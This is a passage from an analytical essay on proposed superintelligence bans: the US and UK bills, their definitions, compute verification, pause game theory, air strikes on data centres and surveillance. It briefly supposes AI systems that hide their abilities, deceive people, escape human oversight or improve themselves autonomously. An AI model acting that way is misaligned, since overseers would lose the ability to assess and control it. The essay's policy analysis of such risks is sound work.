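Bostrom accepts that there would be less pressure to launch superintelligence if medicine could slow ageing without it. He suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years to launch, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. Some commenters wanted him to estimate the chance of such a breakthrough instead of treating it as a side case. He replied that progress has been slow so far, but better medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

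In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) wants to fund progress against ageing now. He argues that despair about ageing makes people willing to gamble on dangerous AI, so a visible success against ageing would make them more careful. He is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is running the experiments he recommends and asks readers for donations.

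The foundation gives several treatments at once to ordinary middle-aged mice. Each treatment repairs a kind of damage that builds up with age, for example by removing worn-out cells. The mice are 18 months old and would normally live to about 30 months. The foundation aims to at least double their remaining time, which would be like treating 50-year-olds who expected to reach 80 and having them live to 110. A first trial combined four treatments between 2023 and 2025. Their benefits added up but fell short of the target. A second trial, with eight treatments, is in a pilot phase, and Wood thinks a third will probably be needed, finishing by the end of 2030.

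He admits that results in mice may not carry over neatly to people. In his scenario, widely available treatments would make older people biologically at least five years younger by 2035 and ten years younger by 2040. If that added ten years to everyone's life expectancy, p* would fall from 19 to 16 per cent, and the best wait, starting from a 50 per cent risk, would lengthen by less than two years. Doubling the remaining 40 years of life would lower p* to about 10 per cent and extend the wait to nearly 16 years.

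Wood gives no evidence that fear of ageing drives AI developers, and he grants that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also push them to hurry. The mouse trials may finish too late to influence a launch in the next few years. But they could save lives whether or not he is right about AI, and they need only the kind of AI that already exists, so a ban on superintelligence would not have to stop them.

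## What the proposed bans forbid, and when they would end

The downsides of a ban depend on what it forbids and how long it lasts. Since October 2025, campaigners and legislators have made four main proposals to prohibit superintelligence, and none is quite a ban at any cost.

The shortest proposed ban is a one-sentence public statement from October 2025, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The same words appear in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders to stop people building AI data centres.

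The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty a month later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without the risks of extinction, instability between states and misuse by malicious people. The treaty has no fixed end date, but the word "premature" fits Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that people will eventually build superintelligence.

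US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Some coverage, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, gives the date as 3 September, but Sanders's office was still calling the bill "forthcoming" that day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

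On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a British bill drafted by ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group. The provisions described here come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version he presented.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What would end it | Penalties | International terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | None | None |
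| Draft treaty, 2025 | Dangerous advances in AI | Development can proceed without extinction, instability or misuse | Force against defiant states, as Yudkowsky describes such a treaty | It is itself an agreement between states |
| US bill: ban | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Only repeal | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies; loss of assets | Government must seek agreements and use tools such as export controls |
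| US bill: pause | Developing systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train | The new department has its staff and its rules | As for the ban | As for the ban |
| UK bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Only repeal | Up to life in prison; company fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Government must seek a worldwide ban |

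### How close they come to a ban at any cost

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare their proposed penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which means it would be dissolved and could never do business again. A British court would have to confiscate a convicted developer's models, data and hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction.

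A severe penalty does not commit a government to unlimited sacrifice. Murder carries a life sentence in Britain, but no government spends everything it has on preventing it. Neither bill would require unlimited sacrifice to keep the ban either. The American bill would require the government to pursue agreements, work with allies and restrict exports. The British bill would require ministers to hold international meetings twice a year and seek a treaty with measures to persuade other countries to join. The British offences would not apply to work done wholly abroad.

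ControlAI comes nearest to absolute precaution in its treatment of benefits. Developers on trial could not defend themselves by showing that they had meant to produce "benefits of any kind", even a cure for cancer. But ministers writing safety rules under the same law would have to keep the burden on developers in proportion to the danger. Before ordering an emergency halt, they would also have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

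None of the four proposals is a ban at any cost, which would have to be both permanent and enforced by any means. Yudkowsky would go furthest to enforce a ban, since he would accept the bombing of data centres, but his institute's treaty is meant to end one day. The two bills would ban superintelligence indefinitely but would not commit anyone to a war.

### When the bans would end

The 2025 statement requires both broad consensus and public agreement before the prohibition ends. Broad consensus is a lower standard than proof, so a few researchers who shared Yampolskiy's view that lasting control is impossible could not keep the prohibition in force by themselves. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or which country's public had to agree.

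The harm done by waiting can affect when the prohibition ends only through public support. People dying of an incurable disease could support taking the risk, but even a unanimous public could not lift the prohibition while most scientists thought superintelligence unsafe. In Bostrom's simplest model, people who care only about their own life expectancy should stop waiting once the risk of extinction falls to about 19 per cent. Scientists would hardly call that safe, so the prohibition would last longer than those people would want. The prohibition suits people who also care about future generations much better.

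Scher and colleagues set a harder condition because, even if developers could give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intended, a criminal might misuse it and states might fight over it. Taken literally, the condition might never be met, since any technology with military uses can be misused. The states in the treaty would therefore have to decide how much risk to accept, as a regulator judging a safety case would.

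The end of the American pause would depend little on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department's staff, and a president who wanted faster progress could shorten it by hiring quickly and approving lenient rules.

The American ban on superintelligence itself would continue after the pause, and neither bill has a test that developers could pass to end the ban. Both bans would therefore be permanent in the ordinary sense that they would last unless Congress or a later British parliament repealed them. They would give companies little reason to pay for the research that might justify repeal.

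### Whether the definitions cover AI now on sale

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems easily modified to do so. According to Stan, the text they introduced on 23 September covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other tasks.

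Whether today's AI beats human performance in most domains depends on which humans the law refers to. Suppose officials listed 100 kinds of mental work and tested a model on all of them. The invented results below illustrate how much the answer changes with the comparison group.

| The model is compared with | Domains in which it does better | Is it a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The average adult | 85 | Yes |
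| A typical professional in each field | 55 | Yes |
| The best person in each field | 15 | No |

The average adult cannot write a computer program, translate Latin or interpret an X-ray, so models now on sale may well have passed the lowest standard already. Officials could also change a model's result by counting mathematics as twenty domains instead of one.

Whether a model counts as superintelligent also depends on the kind of test, because AI does best on short questions with clear answers and worse on whole jobs. At OpenAI, for example, people still supply most of the research ideas. A court would probably decide that current models are superintelligent if it used exam questions and compared them with average adults, but not if it compared them with professionals doing their whole jobs.

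Critics have used this against the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Caleb Max, who heads an association that favours business-friendly AI laws, said some executives could claim to have crossed the bill's threshold already, which would make it a ban on AI in practice, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* expects that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems to be what the sponsors intend, since Casar has said that he does not want to pause all AI and hopes for medical breakthroughs from it. But a developer facing 20 years in prison would want more certainty about what the bill covers.

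Sanders and Casar could solve much of this problem by covering only systems that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field, which no model on sale does. But like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, that would not cover a machine that surpassed people only at AI research.

The pause sets its limit at 10²⁵ training operations, which avoids arguments about human ability because developers know roughly how many operations a training run takes. That limit is not high by current standards. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would stop work on nearly any model meant to compete with today's best. The limit will also become a worse guide to danger over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year, then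 after four years a developer could match a 10²⁵ system with about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, subvert or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with people. TRT Haber reported that the group's leaders praised Sanders and Casar for similar wording about overthrowing the federal government, because it means legislators don't have to work out in advance how such an AI would function.

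*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to defining a ban by outcome because regulators have to act before the harm occurs. If an AI can hide its abilities, nobody may be able to show that it could defeat an army until it tries. The essay instead recommends precise thresholds for dangerous precursors, which is how nuclear treaties succeeded, and strict liability, under which a developer who crosses a threshold is liable whatever they intended.

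ControlAI's draft partly meets this objection by also restricting four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who deliberately made an AI materially better at one of these skills could go to prison for life. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or recklessness, but if a skill had materially improved, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk.

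Restricting precursors early also restricts a lot of useful work. A security company might train an AI to find its clients' weaknesses before criminals do, but the AI could use the same skill without the clients' permission. "Acquiring money" includes earning enough revenue to pay for services or staff, which is what someone would want an AI running an online shop to do. ControlAI's list of dangerous technologies mentions vehicles that can cause physical harm, so it might cover an AI that designed lorries by itself.

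The main definition is also broad. An AI that could break into military networks and evade the police might meet it even if it were very bad at most other tasks. Sobel and ControlAI used a narrower definition in an earlier proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, so a system would have to be able to do all three.

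### Separating self-improvement from ordinary research

A ban on superintelligence forbids the result of an intelligence explosion, whereas a ban on recursive self-improvement would forbid the process. How much the second ban would cover depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. OpenAI's definition is so broad that the ban would stop a programmer at an AI company from letting a chatbot correct a line of code. Anthropic's requires full autonomy, so companies could still automate everything except the last human decision.

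Casar said his bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill does this through a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. TRT Haber reported that the list also includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

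This approach restricts systems based on what they can do, whatever people use them for. If the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic counts as greatly accelerating research, then Claude, which Anthropic sells to the public, already has a forbidden characteristic. A hospital might lose access to Claude even though nobody there did any AI research. The restriction on deception could also cover existing chatbots, since they can already mislead people. The list of precursors therefore threatens existing products more directly than the phrase about most domains.

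ControlAI's draft instead forbids an activity. It would be an offence to have AI carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. The table applies this rule to three cases.

| How a company uses AI | Result under ControlAI's draft |
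|---|---|
| A researcher chooses a method, asks an AI to write the code and checks it | Lawful |
| A person approves a plan in the evening, and an AI runs 200 experiments overnight, choosing each in the light of the last | Lawful if the whole night is one stage; an offence if each experiment is a stage |
| An AI chooses its own research and trains its successor, and nobody approves the steps | An offence, with up to life in prison |

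A law can therefore separate ordinary use of AI in research from the kind of self-improvement people fear most. Cases between the two are harder to classify, and the leading companies are moving towards them. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, and whether that would be legal would depend on how a court interpreted "material stage".

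The draft also has a loophole. ControlAI's definition of the precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such rule for the approval of research. An employee could approve 1,000 of an AI's proposals in an eight-hour day, spending about 29 seconds on each, and the company might still be within the law. Parliament could require the employee to understand each proposal, but inspectors would then have to judge how well employees understood work that was becoming too advanced for them.

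Even with this loophole, the rule would limit an explosion, because the loop could not run faster than people could approve its steps. A company that wanted to go faster would have to hire more people.

### Slowing down instead

Many people who build AI want to slow its development without a permanent ban. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Heads of state have also called for control of the most advanced AI systems, though "control" could mean anything from inspections to a moratorium.

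Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but he would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would slow development far more in an explosion than at first. If a new generation of AI takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI cut the building time to a week, the same wait would make the cycle about fourteen times as long. However fast building became, companies could complete at most four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. This limit rules out the extreme case in which all the doublings finish within two years. But if each generation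 doubled AI's ability, four to six generations a year would still multiply it by 16 to 64.

Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, none of which produces a "much stronger" model, even though ten successive gains of 10 per cent would multiply ability by about 2.6.

Miotti objects that slowing down leaves the threat in place. He is right if companies do nothing useful with the extra time, and a short delay may not be enough even if they do. For example, a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year is still about 40 per cent after two years. But Amodei's plan could do more than delay. If the government could block risky training and nobody could show that the next model was safe, officials could keep blocking it, which would amount to a conditional moratorium. Whether they would do so is uncertain, because the plan leaves the decision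 to them, while Miotti wants the law to settle it beforehand.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who formerly led research at Meta, opposes prohibition because he thinks the danger is remote. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm for now, because nobody could build what it forbids. His view is a better argument against the American pause, which would stop work on very large models, dangerous or not.

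### The bills' prospects

The American bill [remains in committee](#), and it faced long odds from the start in a Congress that Republicans control.

If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Several employees of AI companies support it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

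Some people who share the sponsors' worries do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, agreed that Congress should act quickly but thought the bill neglected other ways to prevent harm, such as independent organisations that check companies' safety practices.

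The British government will not back Sobel's bill, though it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Sobel hopes his bill will at least force ministers to confront the danger, and he wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He and more than 125 other parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

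President Trump has rejected the idea of a ban outright. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He also said the American government would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in its documents, which could make a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI. Reuters reported in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

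Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping.

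## Whether a ban could hold, and what enforcing it could bring about

Trump and Xi would gain little from a deal unless each could check what the other was doing. The argument for absolute precaution assumes they could, since its fourth premise is that a ban would prevent an intelligence explosion. Whether a ban would do so depends on what inspectors can see and on what governments would do to a country that refused to stop.

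### What inspectors can watch

No instrument measures how dangerous an AI system is. Nuclear inspectors have had an easier job. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they measured neutrons to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends watching for large training runs. These are only a rough sign of danger, but they need many specialised chips, which makes them easier to detect.

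New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies help make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. There, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the operator's declared work. If they still had doubts, they could switch the site off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year, covering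 where exported chips are, who uses them and what for.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Even a site with several times the power of 10,000 H100s might escape notice if a government deliberately hid it.

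Failing to detect a site with 10,000 H100 chips would be a serious gap in enforcement. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half capacity the site would take a little over two days to complete 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in a training run. Inspectors therefore could not rely on searching for buildings, and would also need informants and good records of where chips had gone. Intelligence agencies may, however, be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

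Research on better algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two large language models, which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods behind them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

Governments would have to watch people instead. Scher lists 28 possible methods, some of which might prove undesirable. They include rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors in AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable AI, which makes the task more manageable, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them without their colleagues noticing. But AI now does a growing share of the research. If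 it came to do nearly all of it, a secret project would need very few researchers, and inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview.

### How a computing limit wears away

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and training a dangerous system would take 32 times as many. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, then after five years the system would take only 10²⁴ operations, and a developer could train it without breaking the treaty.

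Past progress was faster than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year.

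| Computing needed falls | Share still needed after five years | When a run 32 times over the limit fits under it |
|---|---|---|
| By half each year | 1/32 | 5 years |
| By half every 8.4 months | About 1/140 | 3.5 years |
| To a third each year | 1/243 | 3.2 years |
| To a sixtieth each year | About 1 in 780 million | 10 months |

Small groups of chips would also become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half capacity, would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, after five years the same chips could match that result in about six and a half weeks, and cheaper hardware would let more people afford them. Governments could respond by lowering the limits on both unmonitored chips and computation,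 but each reduction would bring more universities and small businesses under inspection.

These rates come from years in which anyone could do the research. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, halving would take ten years and the limit in the example would last for fifty. That is probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first. One discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold by itself.

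*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the improvement over a decade at about 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it may have been only 20-fold. Computers too small to monitor might therefore become dangerous more slowly than the table implies, which would make a ban somewhat easier to maintain.

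A limit on training also has to take effect before developers train a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but Barnett notes that a handful can run it afterwards. Each copy of the largest open models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so the company's best models may already be close to meeting that definition. If they are, inspectors would have to check what people run as well as what they train, which is a much larger job.

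Even committed supporters of a treaty do not expect it to hold indefinitely. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that a treaty would be a stopgap lasting perhaps 10 or 20 years. He thought it impossible to permanently stop people from building superintelligence.

### How long the fear of discovery would work

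Inspectors do not have to catch every violation if the risk of discovery deters governments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the model shows how such an agreement could work but does not predict how long a real one would last.

Each government scores 2.5 if both comply. One that secretly advances scores 3.2 if it gets away with it and 1 if the other finds out in time and resumes the race. If c is the chance of discovery in time, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2c on average. This is less than the 2.5 for complying when c is above about 32 per cent.

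The leader has to discover the cheating before the follower overtakes it. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. The leader would have 12 months to respond if the cheating began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive over time, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The agreement would last 31.8 months if monitoring were half as expensive, and neither country would sign it if monitoring were twice as expensive.

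A treaty could slow this clock by capping chip production, though that would also leave fewer chips for the AI it allowed.

This kind of deterrence would not satisfy someone who wants a ban at any cost. If the chance of discovery were 32 per cent, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 1 per cent would take 12 times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, about seven times the most that either country would be willing to pay for in Gan's example.

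### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cloning

Governments have restrained dangerous or unwelcome technologies before, and their success depended largely on how visible the work was, how much armies wanted the result and how many people could produce it.

| Technology | Visibility | Military value | Who could produce it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Very high | A few dozen states at most | Nine countries have them |
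| Biological weapons | Low | Uncertain, since they are hard to aim | Many laboratories | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Human cloning | Low until a birth | Almost none | Many laboratories could try | No confirmed birth |
| Large AI training runs | High, but falling | Very high | A few companies | No ban yet |
| Research on AI algorithms | Low | Very high | Tens of thousands of people, and AI | No ban yet |

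Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging comparison for controlling chips. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Bourgon thinks large data centres may be even easier to stop than uranium plants, because many countries can mine uranium while very few companies can make advanced chips. He also told Clearer Thinking, however, that everyone could see the danger of nuclear weapons after two cities had been destroyed, and that there was much less money to be made from them. A more serious problem with the comparison is that a treaty can be a partial success even if nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a ban would have failed completely if nine countries built superintelligence.

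A ban on AI research would resemble the ban on biological weapons. Research on biological weapons is easy to hide because it looks like ordinary medical research, and the 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons, which Moscow admitted only in 1992. Superintelligence would tempt governments more than biological weapons do, since a disease can spread back to the country that released it and has no commercial use. But the Soviet programme did not depend on chips from a few foreign companies, as a secret AI programme would.

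Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. The bans have held although many laboratories have the basic skills, probably because few people want a clone and no country would become more powerful by producing one. Bourgon makes a similar argument from the taboo on altering genes that children will inherit, saying that tens of thousands of scientists could do it and almost none do. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo, announcing in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The taboo survived because his violation did not make the next one easier to get away with. A single violation of a ban on superintelligence, however, might leave nobody able to enforce the ban again.

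### Bombing data centres

If inspectors found a forbidden project and its government refused to close it, other countries would have to decide how far to go to stop it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Mindplex reported that he took much the same position in the January 2026 debate.

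Defenders see the threat of strikes on data centres as ordinary enforcement. Laws and treaties often rest on a threat of force, and countries may never have to carry out a clear threat, because few governments would spend billions on a data centre they expected others to destroy. Barnett compares such strikes to the most extreme measures countries have taken against nuclear proliferation. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate only if those failed.

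However, a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Bombing a country that never signed is closer to starting a war than to enforcing an agreement, and the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A defender of such a strike could reply that an uncontrollable AI threatens every country as much as an armed attack does. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban. But the leaders of the bombed country are presumably less worried, or they would have stopped too, so they might well see the strike as aggression and retaliate.

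The threat of attack is also least credible against the two countries best able to build a superintelligence, because both have nuclear weapons. If either broke the treaty, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the project continue.

Suppose a data centre adds 2 percentage points to the risk of human extinction. Bombing it would remove that risk but carry a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. Such a war would have a 95 per cent chance of killing 2 billion people and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

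| | Let the project continue | Bomb it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths among people alive today | 160 million | 230 million |

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would bomb the data centre, while someone who counts only people alive today would not. This also depends on the intelligence about the site being right. If only one suspected site in four were dangerous, bombing one would remove half a percentage point of risk on average and add the same amount, so even someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would have no reason to do it. Governments do make such mistakes, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors later found did not exist.

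A successful strike might achieve less than its planners hoped. It would destroy the chips but not copies of a finished model stored elsewhere, so it would have to come before training ended. The developers might also hide their work better afterwards. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret programme.

A government committed to a ban at any cost could not treat any of this as a reason to hold back.

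### From inspection to surveillance

As computing needs fell, enforcers would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually perhaps everyone's. Nick Bostrom explored where that could lead in his 2019 paper on the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which he imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if only a few people wanted to destroy a city, civilisation could hardly survive their attacks.

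Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point discover something so destructive that civilisation will very probably be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the three features of today's world that Bostrom thinks would leave it so exposed. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from acting, no reliable authority can make countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

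Nobody can be confident of removing the last of these features, so Bostrom considered much stronger policing and global government. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He did not recommend building such a system now, and he knew it could entrench a tyranny. But his reasoning explains how people who start by wanting to inspect data centres could end up wanting to inspect everyone, because they could not ignore any gap in surveillance if one undetected project would be fatal.

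Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen takes it seriously and contrasts it with a "Friendly World", in which people can keep making discoveries without finding one that makes human extinction almost inevitable. He wants to keep most of the benefits of a free society either way, and is attracted to Bostrom's idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This needs much less surveillance, but it may not be enough if a superintelligence could defeat any defence people had prepared.

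The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed having an AI enforce a ban. His "AI Nanny", described in 2012, would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to surveillance systems and robots worldwide. It would prevent anyone from building a more powerful AI before people understood the consequences. It would also work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would have to avoid actions that a strong majority of humanity opposed. Goertzel wanted strong safeguards against the Nanny changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and he would require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

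Unlike a permanent ban, the AI Nanny would offer many of the benefits people hoped to get from superintelligence. But building it would require people to solve much of the problem it was supposed to give them time to solve. A machine that could police the whole world would be extremely dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong, and nobody could safely test it at full power first. Building it would probably be a crime under both the American and the British bills.

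### How a pause could go wrong

Even a pause without air strikes or universal surveillance could do harm. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways this might happen. He thinks many of them are quite plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Most concern where AI development would go during a pause or how the pause would affect politics.

A ban might push the work to less cautious countries, secret projects or the military, especially if it exempted national security. This extends More's argument that partial relinquishment disarms only responsible people. When asked about a pause, US Vice President Vance wondered whether China would pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up,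 and a joint pause by the two countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. OpenAI saw a small version of this problem when it restricted its Astra models and its researchers moved most of the work to other models.

Defenders of the ban reply that this is a reason to make it international. They can also point out that followers learn much from leaders. In Gan's model, a follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so when the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. That percentage comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of Chinese companies, but the effect is plausible, and it lets a careful country pause alone for a short time.

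Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large training runs. If computing power doubled every six months during a two-year pause, and better algorithms halved the amount needed each year, developers would return to 16 times the computing power and need only a quarter as much for the same result. Their effective computing power could then jump 64-fold at once, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between or learn from their mistakes.

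Scher and colleagues would prevent most of this by restricting research and controlling chips as well as training, which makes the ban more intrusive. A less intrusive remedy would be to raise the limit gradually when the pause ended. If regulators let effective computing power double every six months, a 64-fold increase would take three years. This would work only if countries agreed not to race once the pause no longer stopped them.

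What happens after the pause may matter more than its length. In one version of Gan's model, the first country to finish developing its AI removes the danger from the other country's AI, and a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. In another version, the second country keeps developing its AI regardless, and the same pause leaves a 79 per cent chance.

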